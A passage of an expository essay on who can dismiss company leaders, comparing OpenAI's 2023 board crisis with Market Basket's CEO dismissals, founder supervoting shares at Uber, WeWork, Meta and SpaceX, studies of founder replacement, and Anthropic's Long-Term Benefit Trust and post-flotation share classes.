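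The directors couldn't tell who was bluffing. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the threats and gave Altman more leverage. She also said the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors as they weighed how best to serve the nonprofit's mission.

The prospect of staff moving to Microsoft helps explain why directors with no shareholders to please gave in. According to the staff letter, the board had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That position makes some sense if the alternative is a dangerous company that nobody can control, but much less if the same people resume the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no authority over them. Nadella boasted that year, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". If the directors had held out, they might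 have lost the company without slowing or redirecting its research.

### Market Basket, twice

The boards of Market Basket, a chain of about ninety grocery stores in New England, have dismissed the same chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, twice, with opposite results. The best account is *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), by the Delaware judge who heard the dispute over the second dismissal.

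In June 2014 a relative changed sides in a long family feud and gave a rival branch a majority of the shares in Market Basket, a supermarket chain. That branch installed a new board majority, which dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, for failing to give the board information or meet with its members. OpenAI's directors later made a similar complaint about their own chief executive. Market Basket employees walked out, warehouse workers and drivers stopped delivering fresh produce, many suppliers refused orders, and customers shopped elsewhere. The walkout lasted six weeks, according to Boston 25 News, and the chain lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. It ended when Demoulas and his three sisters agreed to buy out their cousins for $1.6 billion, and he returned as chief executive.

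These workers had no offer of jobs elsewhere like the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff. They could still put pressure on the company because a grocer with empty shelves loses money every day, and the owners had a buyer they could sell to. But their revolt took weeks, while OpenAI's staff got most of what they wanted in about two days.

The sisters, who together held about 60% of the shares after the buyout, came to feel shut out as well. Between 2019 and 2023 they put three independent directors on the five-member board: Steven Collins, Jay Hachigian and Michael Keyes. The three tried for years to work with Demoulas, who refused even to give out his mobile number. In August 2024 they asked him in writing for budgets, board approval of projects costing over $10 million, presentations by other managers, no celebration of the 2014 revolt, and a successor who was not one of his children.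 He made no concrete progress on any of these requests. At a meeting in January 2025 he pounded the table and asked each director in turn whether they would fire him.

The directors then began planning for a dismissal. Hachigian sounded out a possible interim chief executive. He and Collins asked a retired executive whether staff would walk out if anything happened to Demoulas, and the executive doubted it. In April, two people told them separately that Demoulas's lieutenants were pressing employees to choose sides. Demoulas also had the company pay employees $15 million in bonuses without telling the board, to thank them for 2014.

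The three directors hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and three public relations firms, and drafted suspension letters and press statements in advance. They formed an executive committee that left out Bill Shea, the one remaining director they expected to tip Demoulas off. On 28 May 2025 they suspended Demoulas with pay pending an investigation. They also suspended his lieutenants, his children and his brother-in-law that day.

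Demoulas fought back. His spokesperson's firm set up a website that published contact details for the directors and the sisters, some of whom received death threats. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to rally employees until the company obtained an injunction. But the stores kept running. Two weeks after the suspension, *What's happening inside Market Basket?* (Chesto, 2025) reported Hachigian's claim that sales were up on the year before. Two headquarters employees who supported Demoulas told Chesto that the office had become hostile and nobody was in charge.

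Quinn Emanuel's investigators interviewed directors and 24 current and former employees. They concluded that Demoulas had condoned, and more likely orchestrated, a plan for another walkout if the board dismissed him. The firm was already advising the directors and later represented them at trial, so its report was not neutral. After mediation failed, the directors dismissed Demoulas in September, without cause, and made the chief financial officer interim chief executive.

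Laster upheld the dismissal on 20 April 2026. Demoulas had argued that the directors were serving his sisters, but Laster found that they had acted in good faith for the company. He ruled that they could listen to large shareholders as long as they made up their own minds, and that they could dismiss a chief executive despite excellent financial results. He also rejected the idea that a board must warn a chief executive in time for him to block his own removal. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) explains that directors may surprise a colleague but may not misrepresent the purpose of a meeting to him. The directors could also act on credible reports of a walkout before investigating them, because how much to find out first "is itself a business judgment", according to the ruling as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required*.

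The Concord Monitor (2026) reported that within a week the board named a new president, Casassa, who had started at the company as a teenage bagger in 1976. Demoulas later announced that he would not appeal.

Some of the directors' preparation probably contributed to the calm. They had spent nine months building a written record before they acted, and they suspended Demoulas and the people most able to organise a walkout on the same day. OpenAI's board, by contrast, left the whole executive team in place under an interim chief executive who soon sided with Altman.

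But the two Market Basket dismissals also differed in other ways. In 2025 the directors had the backing of owners with 60% of the shares, who showed no sign of selling. The staff may also have been less inclined to revolt, judging by the retired executive's doubts. OpenAI's directors had no owners behind them, and the company's main investor, Microsoft, was recruiting its staff. The directors could have explained themselves sooner if they had prepared better, but Microsoft's offer would still have stood.

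Legal authority does little to explain the different results. The directors behind the OpenAI dismissal acted secretly and quickly and excluded unfriendly colleagues, and Laster accepted versions of all three practices at Market Basket. He said the Market Basket directors had acted in good faith, but he did not call their decisions wise: "Only time will tell whether their decisions turn out well".

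### Losing the staff without a dismissal

A board can lose its company's staff without dismissing anyone. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the founders of the AI company Inflection, along with most of its staff. Microsoft paid to license Inflection's models rather than buying the company, and Inflection carried on with a new chief executive and a different business. The directors still had models to license, so the investors got something back. But the investors had backed a particular team to build a leading AI company, and that team now worked for Microsoft.

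Murati faced a smaller version of this at Thinking Machines Lab, the company she founded after leaving OpenAI. In July 2025 it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that October, according to eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders*. In January 2026 three more members of the founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote that the move had "been in the works for several weeks" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026)). At least two others resigned after a tense staff meeting, and more were in talks to leave, according to Sources' *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*.

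The two sides disagree about why the company fired Zoph, its chief technology officer. *Sources* cites a report by *Wired* that it was for misconduct, including sharing confidential information with competitors. Simo told OpenAI's staff that Murati fired him after he said he was considering leaving. Whichever account is right, Murati's formal power to fire Zoph did not let her make him stay or stop him and the others from joining a competitor.

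### What the board still controls

When staff leave, a board keeps the company's name, cash, contracts and property, but how much these are worth depends on the business. Market Basket owns the real estate under eighty of its ninety stores, and managers who resign cannot take the stores with them. Staff who leave an AI company cannot easily take its models and computers either, but competitors have their own, and the models lose value quickly without researchers to improve them. California, where OpenAI is based, also refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

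OpenAI's board was especially weak because Microsoft already supplied the company's computers and held rights to its technology. A board that rented computing power from several suppliers and gave none of them broad rights to its models would have more bargaining power. Employees could still leave, but they would have less computing power and technology to start again with.

Boards can also make leaving more expensive for each employee, for example by spreading share awards over several years. But an employee with a large unvested stake also loses a lot if the share price falls, so she has more reason to oppose a dismissal that frightens investors. A bigger stake would make Maya more reluctant to quit but also more willing to sign.

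### Staff pressure as a check on the board

Perhaps the staff were right to step in. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors and answered to no shareholders, so hardly anyone else could correct them. Employees had worked with Altman every day, while three of the four directors who dismissed him were part-time outsiders. The board had given the staff almost no reasons for its decision. In an article republished by Rutgers, the labour scholar Rebecca Givan said OpenAI's workers had probably realised they "didn't have a strong voice" and began to exert one by acting together. Even Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman, regretted his vote within three days.

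A board that cannot persuade even a tenth of its staff should at least consider whether it has misjudged the situation. Events at Market Basket in 2025 also suggest that employees do not automatically revolt in support of a popular boss. If so, a revolt is some evidence that they care about the outcome.

But the staff letter is poor evidence about whether Altman deserved to be fired. The staff did not know what Sutskever and Murati had told the directors, and they had money at stake. Many may have signed sincerely, out of loyalty or because they believed Altman was best for the mission, but the 747 signatures are not 747 independent judgments of his candour. A revolt is also not always the staff's own idea. Laster found that Demoulas had led the 2014 walkout at Market Basket, despite his denials. Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors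 if the other side fired him.

Staff pressure also works unevenly. It protects chief executives whom employees like or whose departure would cost employees money, but it does nothing for customers or the public when they want something different. This matters most at a nonprofit whose directors are supposed to put a public mission ahead of the company's value. Staff pressure would be a good check on such a board only if employees knew the directors' reasons before choosing sides and had less of their savings at stake. Paul Washington, who ran a governance centre at the Conference Board, a business research group, thought OpenAI might have avoided the letter if employees had better understood who held power and how they used it. That might have softened the revolt, but employees would still have had a financial reason to want the share sale, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, to go ahead.

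## Founders who hold most of the votes

Altman couldn't vote out the directors who had dismissed him. He got his job back only because his staff and Microsoft took his side. A founder with enough supervoting shares doesn't need such support, because she can remove the directors, elect new ones and have them reinstate her.

### How a small stake becomes a majority

Companies with supervoting shares usually issue two classes of stock, so investors call them dual-class companies. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The founder, sometimes with other early holders, keeps Class B shares, which typically carry ten. These structures are becoming more common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United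 States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. She has 10*x* votes and everyone else has 1 − *x*, so her share of the total is 10*x*/(10*x* + 1 − *x*). She reaches half the votes when 10*x* equals 1 − *x*, which makes *x* one eleventh, or about 9.1%. More generally, if her shares carry *k* votes each, she needs 1/(*k* + 1) of the equity to reach half.

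| Votes per founder share | Equity needed for half the votes | Votes of a founder with 20% of the equity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 43% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 71% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 83% |

A founder who starts with 40% of a company can therefore sell three quarters of her stake and still have about 53% of the votes.

When a founder holds most of the votes, the board usually keeps its legal power to dismiss her, but the directors know that she can undo the dismissal and that they would probably lose their seats for trying. How fast she can act depends on the company's documents, since some let shareholders act in writing at any time and others make them wait for a meeting. The directors could install a successor in the meantime, but few good candidates would take a job that might end at the next meeting. In practice, the directors can argue with the founder or embarrass her by resigning.

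The formula assumes that only the founder has extra votes. At Uber, others had them too, which made the founder much easier to push out.

### Uber in 2017

Travis Kalanick, chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, owned about 10% of its stock in 2017. He had about 16% of the votes and the venture capital firm Benchmark had about 20%, according to the *Verified Complaint* (2017) in Benchmark's later lawsuit against him. Kalanick would have had a narrow majority if he alone had held ten-vote shares, but other early holders also had extra votes.

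Kalanick also had power over board seats. In June 2016 the shareholders enlarged the board from eight voting directors to eleven and let Kalanick choose all three new directors. Benchmark believed its votes could have blocked the change, and later alleged that it agreed only because he had hidden serious misconduct.

Early in 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, accused Uber of stealing trade secrets. A former Uber engineer, Susan Fowler, wrote about sexual harassment at Uber, and reporters revealed that the company had used software to hide its cars from officials. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, went on leave in June. According to a Bloomberg account carried by TechCentral, Bill Gurley, a Benchmark partner who sat on Uber's board, then spent a weekend collecting investors' signatures. On 20 June two other Benchmark partners found Kalanick at his hotel in Chicago and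 handed him a letter in which five investors, with about 40% of the votes, told him to step down, and he resigned that night.

The investors did not have a majority, and their letter had no legal force. But Kalanick would have needed more than three quarters of the remaining votes to win an open contest for shareholders' support. The alternative to resigning was apparently a public campaign to remove him. Benchmark said in its complaint that it had held back from one in return for promises he made when he resigned. Kalanick said he had accepted the investors' request so that Uber would not "be distracted with another fight".

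Kalanick had to give up the board seat that went with being chief executive, so two days later he appointed himself to one of the three seats he controlled. He had promised to fill the other two with independent people approved by nearly all the directors, but he then refused to sign the amendment that would have made this binding. Benchmark sued in August to cancel all three seats. Fortune (2017) reported that Kalanick called the firm's case "a fabrication" and said it had carried out a secret plan to remove him just after his mother's death.

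After Travis Kalanick lost his job as Uber's chief executive, his right to fill board seats was more useful to him than his extra votes. In early October 2017, the day before the directors were due to vote on cutting his power, two of his nominees joined the board, although directors disagreed about whether he had the right to name them, according to Reuters' *Uber’s Board of Directors Just Added Two Allies of Former CEO* (2017). The nominees were Ursula Burns, a former head of Xerox, and John Thain, a former head of Merrill Lynch.

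Yet all eleven Uber directors then voted for one vote per share and enlarged the board to 17, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. The change reduced Kalanick's share of the votes from 16% to 11% and depended on an investment by the Japanese group SoftBank, according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber Searches For Harmony*. Benchmark gave up its extra votes too. Reuters (2017) reported that SoftBank had threatened to invest in Uber's rival Lyft if it did not get its deal, and that it was offering to buy stock from early investors such as Benchmark, whose stake was worth nearly $9 billion. Benchmark dropped its lawsuit against Kalanick after the deal closed in January 2018, so no judge ruled on whether he had obtained the board seats by fraud.

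Investors with more votes than Kalanick forced him out as Uber's chief executive. Ending the company's supervoting shares required a new investor whose money both sides wanted.

### WeWork and Stability AI

Adam Neumann was in a much stronger position at WeWork, a company that rented out office space. SoftBank had invested in January 2019 at a valuation of $47 billion. When WeWork filed that August to sell shares to the public for the first time, its prospectus showed that Neumann's shares carried 20 votes each and gave him a majority of the votes. His wife would also have had a part in choosing his successor.

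Investors disliked WeWork's losses, Neumann's private dealings with the company and his control over it. In September the company halved his votes to ten per share and removed his wife's role. At ten votes per share, a founder with 20% of the equity would still have 71% of the votes, down from 83%, which is enough to replace the whole board. The flotation stalled, and on 24 September Neumann stepped down as chief executive and agreed to three votes per share, which ended his majority.

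Neumann could have refused to step down as WeWork's chief executive and replaced the directors instead. But the company was close to running out of cash, and a $6 billion bank loan depended on it going public. Neumann had also borrowed heavily against his shares, so he would have suffered personally if WeWork had collapsed.

Neumann's investors still had to negotiate a payment for his votes, whereas Kalanick's had got a resignation with a letter. SoftBank took control in October with a rescue that offered Neumann up to about $1.7 billion, including up to $970 million for his shares, a $185 million consulting fee and a loan of about $500 million to repay his bank debts. SoftBank later backed out of the share purchase and settled his lawsuit in 2021, and he received considerably less for his stock than the original offer.

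Emad Mostaque's departure from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, was similar, except that he received no payout. Coatue, one of the company's main investors, urged him to resign in autumn 2023. The company was struggling to pay for computing power, and several researchers who had developed Stable Diffusion left. Mostaque resigned as chief executive and as a director in March 2024. He wrote that his shares still carried a majority of the votes and control of the board, and that he was leaving because power in AI was too concentrated.

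If he held as many votes as he said, neither Coatue nor the directors could have forced him out. His stated reason for leaving may be sincere, but a founder who cannot pay for computers has little left to control, and that June a new group of investors brought in money and a new chief executive. It is hard to say how much pressure from the earlier investors contributed, since he had resisted it for months.

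A majority of the votes did not protect Neumann, or apparently Mostaque, once their companies needed outside money. This matters for AI companies because training large models is so expensive. A founder who must raise billions every year has to keep investors willing to fund the company, however many votes he holds, while one who can draw on a profitable business is much freer.

### Zuckerberg at Meta

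Mark Zuckerberg is in that freer position. He is the founder, chairman and chief executive of Meta, which can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits. A shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* put his share of the votes at more than 61%.

Figures from Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 support this. Meta (2026) published how many shares were present and what percentage of the total vote they represented, and the newsletter *Meta AGM Results* gave Zuckerberg's vote count. Together, these figures imply that he has about 61% of the votes with 13% to 14% of the shares. That almost exactly matches the formula's prediction, because he owns nearly all of the ten-vote stock.

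A proposal at that meeting to end the dual-class structure received 26.5% of the vote. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, more than three quarters of the other votes were in favour. Outsiders have to estimate this because Meta does not report results by share class. Railpen, a British pension investor, called for that breakdown in its *PRE-DECLARATION* (2026) so that it could see what independent shareholders thought. A proposal to require the breakdown received 20.1% of the vote.

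Meta's directors could still vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, and he could then replace them. He would have to sell or give away about a third of his stake to lose that ability under the present rules.

### Musk, xAI and SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023. As a private company, it did not have to publish who held its votes, and it gave up its public benefit status within about a year. Musk ran it, but it relied on outside investors and lenders to pay for its computers. SpaceX bought it early in 2026, when Musk's bankers were discussing what to do about xAI's debt, according to Fortune (2026). The purchase put xAI inside a much larger company with other sources of income, which probably made Musk less dependent on any one group of AI investors.

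Fortune put Elon Musk's voting power at SpaceX at 79%, while To Vima put it at 83.8%, with 42.5% of the equity. The latest figure, from the amended prospectus of 3 June 2026, is more than 82% after the flotation, according to JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026). With 42.5% of the equity, the formula gives 88%. The reported figures are lower probably mostly because other insiders also hold Class B shares.

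With a majority this large, Musk could replace the directors even under ordinary rules. SpaceX also lets only Class B holders remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, according to the filing, as quoted in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), and he holds most of the Class B shares. SpaceX's directors therefore lack even the temporary power that Meta's directors have.

Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists, a rule the Council of Institutional Investors objected to in a letter to the company (CII (2026)). They therefore don't need to hold 9.1% of all shares to control the board. If Class B shrank to 1% of all shares, its holders would have only about 9% of the general vote but would still choose most of the directors. Class B shares become ordinary shares when their owners sell them, and only Musk, his family and "certain entities"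 may receive new Class B shares, Sen, Kerber and McGee reported. Other insiders will therefore tend to lose voting power as they sell, while Musk's share of the class grows.

Unhappy shareholders have few other options. To Vima reported that SpaceX requires them to arbitrate disputes instead of going to court and restricts the proposals they can put to a vote. The share sale was also expected to bring in tens of billions of dollars, so a threat to withhold money is weaker against Musk than it was against Neumann. Key researchers can still leave, and governments can regulate the company or cancel its contracts, but none of them has a vote on who runs it.

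### What investors pay for founder control

These founders are too few and too unusual to show what supervoting shares do in general. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) is the best large study. Its full sample has 8,277 companies that went public in the United States from 1980 to 2019, of which 695 were dual-class. It measures value by Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets.

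Dual-class companies tend to be older and larger than single-class companies when they go public, and to belong to different industries, so a simple comparison would mislead. Cremers and colleagues therefore paired 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry that went public within two years of them and had between half and twice their assets. Where several companies qualified, the researchers chose the one with the closest profitability.

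At the end of the year they went public, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20, about 14% higher than their partners' 2.81. The advantage then shrank, and seven to nine years after going public it had become a discount, which was about 0.2 points of Q in the long run. The turning point is approximate, because in two of the three extra checks the discount appeared only from the ninth year.

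The early advantage was concentrated in companies that still had a founder in a top position, especially one under 50. Those companies also had the sharpest fall later.

Cremers and colleagues suspect that founders' incentives get worse as they and other insiders sell stock but keep control. In their sample, insiders' average equity stake fell from about 44% to 35% within four years of the IPO, and the gap between their share of votes and their share of equity widened. Q fell by about 0.5 relative to comparable companies where the gap widened, and by about 0.2 where it didn't, though the smaller drop could be due to chance.

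This fits the theory, but insiders who expect trouble may also sell early, in which case the selling would be a symptom of the decline. Matching companies by size and industry has a similar weakness, because it can't account for how excited investors were about the founder. An admired founder can demand both a high price and ten votes per share, and the excitement may fade whatever the voting rules. Cremers and colleagues found similar sales growth in both groups over the first three years, about 42% and 40% a year, which counts against the idea that the dual-class companies just had better prospects. They acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations.

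In the same study, among companies with a founder in a top position at flotation, the founder was still a leader or director eight years later in 88% of dual-class companies and 76% of single-class ones. The gap is smaller than the difference in voting power might suggest. Most founders of single-class companies kept a position without extra votes, and the data do not show how many of the rest left after a fight.

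Tobin's Q is also the wrong measure for some of the failures that matter here. It reflects what investors will pay for a company, so it could stay the same for years while a founder ignored a danger to the public.

### When start-ups replace their founders

Protecting founders from dismissal would do little harm if they were nearly always the best people to run their companies. Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, tested whether they are, using data on 11,929 venture-backed American start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% of these start-ups replaced at least one founder.

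In one version of the analysis, covering 8,879 start-ups, those that replaced a founder were 6.3 percentage points less likely to go public or make an attractive sale. But investors often replace founders because a company is already in trouble, and that trouble may explain the difference.

To get around this, Ewens and Marx used legal changes in fourteen states that made non-compete agreements easier or harder to enforce. These agreements stop employees from joining a competitor. Where enforcement became stricter, start-ups found it harder to hire experienced executives from other companies, and they replaced fewer founders. A change in state law has nothing to do with whether a particular founder is failing, so it shifts the chance of replacement in a way that is closer to an experiment.

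With this method the result reversed. *Internet Appendix of "Founder Replacement and Startup Performance"* reports that, in the same version, replacing a founder raised the chance of a successful outcome by 42 percentage points. The margin of error runs from about 11 to 73 points, and another version gave 90 points, which is hard to believe. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article for managers, reports that a 14% increase in the probability of replacement predicted a 25% higher probability of success.

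The method works only if the legal changes affected start-ups' success solely through founder replacement. That is debatable, since non-compete agreements also affect a start-up's ability to hire and keep engineers. The appendix shows no clear link between the legal changes and the number of successful sales and flotations in a state, which is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate is imprecise.

Replacing a founder also helped more when the founder left the company altogether. Ewens and Marx speculate that a founder who stays may confuse employees or undermine the successor. Uber may be an example, since Benchmark alleged in its complaint that Kalanick's presence on the board drove away candidates for his old job.

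Other research is less encouraging about removing founders. Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish start-ups and reported that those that replaced the founder failed much more often, though the survivors grew considerably faster. The study was correlational and had no equivalent of the legal changes, so the failures may again reflect trouble that began before the founder was replaced. Kim and Kim (2026), in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, found that a founder's departure affects staff retention more in older and larger start-ups. Ewens and Marx's result may therefore not carry over to a leading AI company whose researchers joined because of its founder, since the typical company in their data was young and small.

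Their study weakens the claim that investors who replace founders usually do harm. It also suggests that supervoting shares keep some founders in charge of companies that would have done better under someone else. A count of leadership crises would not include these cases.

### Long horizons and time limits

Founders usually defend supervoting shares by saying that they need time, because a project may lose money for a decade before it pays off, and shareholders who see only the losses may force the company to abandon it. Ritter's figures, as reported by Lichtenberg, give this some support. Technology companies that went public with two classes of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

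Meta's shares lost nearly two thirds of their value in 2022 while Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality, and many investors would have overruled him if they could. The shares later more than recovered. But Zuckerberg had also cut costs and thousands of jobs, much as his critics wanted, so he and his critics can both take credit for the recovery.

The argument could extend to safety at an AI company. A founder who cannot be outvoted could delay a profitable model for a year because it seemed dangerous, but could also release it early over the directors' objections. Supervoting shares make the company's caution depend on the founder's judgement without improving that judgement.

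A time limit on the founder's extra votes would still protect young companies. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel propose that the other shareholders vote on whether the founder keeps them a fixed number of years after the company goes public. If they refused, every share would have one vote. Cremers and colleagues think this vote should come no earlier than the seventh year, when the average discount begins.

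If founders are right that their plans need more time, they should often be able to persuade shareholders to extend their voting control. The strongest objection is that the vote might come at a bad moment. Meta went public in 2012, so a ten-year limit would have put the vote in the middle of the 2022 slump. A founder might also avoid slow projects as the deadline approached. A longer notice period or a second vote a year later would reduce both problems without making the founder's control permanent.

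Waiting for founders to give up their votes voluntarily does not work well. Only 124 of the 695 dual-class companies moved to a single class within nine years of flotation, even though Q rose by an average of 0.14 in the year of the change. A founder with 15% of the equity gets only 15% of such a gain and gives up control to obtain it. Investors' best chance to get a time limit on the founder's extra votes is therefore before the flotation, while the founder still needs their money, though SpaceX's investors did not get one.

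Even a seven-year limit on founder control would be slow for AI. Founder control looks best for shareholders in the first six years, but a serious accident with an AI model could happen as easily in the second year as in the eighth. Until the limit took effect, the directors would be unable to make a founder's dismissal last.

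## Trusts and foundations that choose the directors

A founder with supervoting shares can protect a company's mission for as long as she cares about it. A company can instead give power over its directors to people who don't profit from its shares. Anthropic combines the two approaches, with a trust that elects most of its directors and seven co-founders who hold a majority of the votes on nearly everything else.

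### A shareholder with no stake

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can both elect and remove these directors through a single share, called Class T in Anthropic's prospectus. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that everyone who can hold an ordinary company's directors to account has money at stake, and that PBC status doesn't give the public any power over them. The Trust is supposed to fill that gap, mainly in "extreme events" such as a decision about a model that might be catastrophically dangerous.

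In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for beneficiaries, such as a child, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which has a goal but no beneficiaries, so someone else must have the right to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped Anthropic design the arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. By their account, if the trustees neglected the mission, the parties able to sue them would be the same company and stockholders the Trust is meant to restrain.

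Anthropic's trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and trustees have chosen their successors since. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that they choose by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does no work, but also one who annoys the other trustees. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments, but the trustees make the final choice.

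Under an agreement with Anthropic, the trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, according to Morley and colleagues. OpenAI's old board could have used such a right. Anthropic can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a cost that clearly exceeds the benefit. How useful the right is depends on whether the trustees know what to ask for.

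Anthropic must tell the Trust in advance, without being asked, about certain actions that could greatly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter in force before the flotation: transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the trustees time to persuade or replace the directors they elected before the deal closes.

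The Trust does not run the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. Some press accounts describe the trustees as more powerful. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions. The trustees can probably do that only indirectly, through the directors, unless a private agreement gives them a veto.

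### From one seat to four

In 2023 the Trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. The company argued that a young business works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more once its products affect more of society. A slow start also gave the company time to correct mistakes in the design.

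The board later grew to seven seats, and the Trust became entitled to choose four of the directors. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board.

That majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The Trust had still not replaced him by early October. Its three remaining directors were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei had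 the deciding vote for at least four months, even though the Trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board.

The board is not known to have split over any decision in those months, but the vacancy shows that a structure can work differently from how it is described without anyone breaking a rule.

### The board after the flotation

Anthropic (2026) announced that its first public share sale closed on 20 November 2026. The company now has five classes of stock, and only Class A is on sale to the public.

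| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Trust | Four of the seven directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
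| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects three directors, and the founders' share decides that vote as long as most of the founders agree. In September, Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, said the three would be the Amodei siblings and someone not yet named. Before the flotation, investors elected one director through their own class of shares. The founders' share now controls the vote for every seat the Trust does not fill, so outside investors lost the most from the change.

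Lichtenberg explains that if the founders can't form a majority among themselves, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. A serious quarrel among the founders would leave the decision to ordinary shareholders.

According to Zinner, the Trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats. Without that approval, the Trust could be sure of only three of the seven seats, the same number the founders have and one short of a majority. The fourth seat could stay empty, as Kreps's did.

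Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust controls most board seats. It therefore exempts Anthropic from some of its usual requirements, including an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another reprint of a Reuters report, says the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, though the committee cannot reject their choice. The exemption therefore lets Amodei learn early who will join the body that elects most of her board.

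The founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder leaves that company by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. When the share lapses, Anthropic will switch to a staggered board with three-year terms. Companies have long used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, which is why investors tend to dislike them. While the Trust kept its share, a buyer of all Anthropic's voting stock could still elect only three directors, so the staggered terms are a second barrier. They would matter most if the Trust had lost its power or left seats empty.

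### Who can change or end the Trust

Morley and colleagues list three ways to make a major change to the Trust or its rights. The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it. The trustees and the directors could agree to it, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, so this route is no longer available. A supermajority of the stockholders could also impose it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this third route a "failsafe", and the required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained power.

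Longterm Wiki, a site that uses AI to check claims against documents, found two thresholds in an earlier version of the charter, one involving 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders and the other requiring 85% of the total voting power. Anthropic has since amended its charter, so these figures show only how high the thresholds once were. In the version that loops read in October, converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. He concluded that any way of overriding the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was private.

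The flotation gave employees a say in the company's governance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees hold Class E stock for such votes, which are limited to a short list of protected matters. Stokel-Walker similarly says that the structure is very difficult to change and that doing so needs substantial agreement from several parties.

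Public shareholders can't end the Trust by themselves. If votes under the failsafe were counted as in a general election of directors, the founders' share would carry 50.1% of the vote and all the Class A shares together only 49.9%. With the founders' share in favor, a 75% threshold would also require about half of the Class A votes, and an 85% threshold would require about 70% of them. The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which would supply some of those votes.

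Anthropic's founders and staff are the people who could most plausibly end the Trust. This protects it well against impatient investors but much less well in a dispute with the founders. Employees hold shares, work for the founders and may trust them more than they trust four or five outside trustees. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get their way, but Anthropic's staff could decide such a dispute by voting their shares with the founders.

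### What critics say about the Trust

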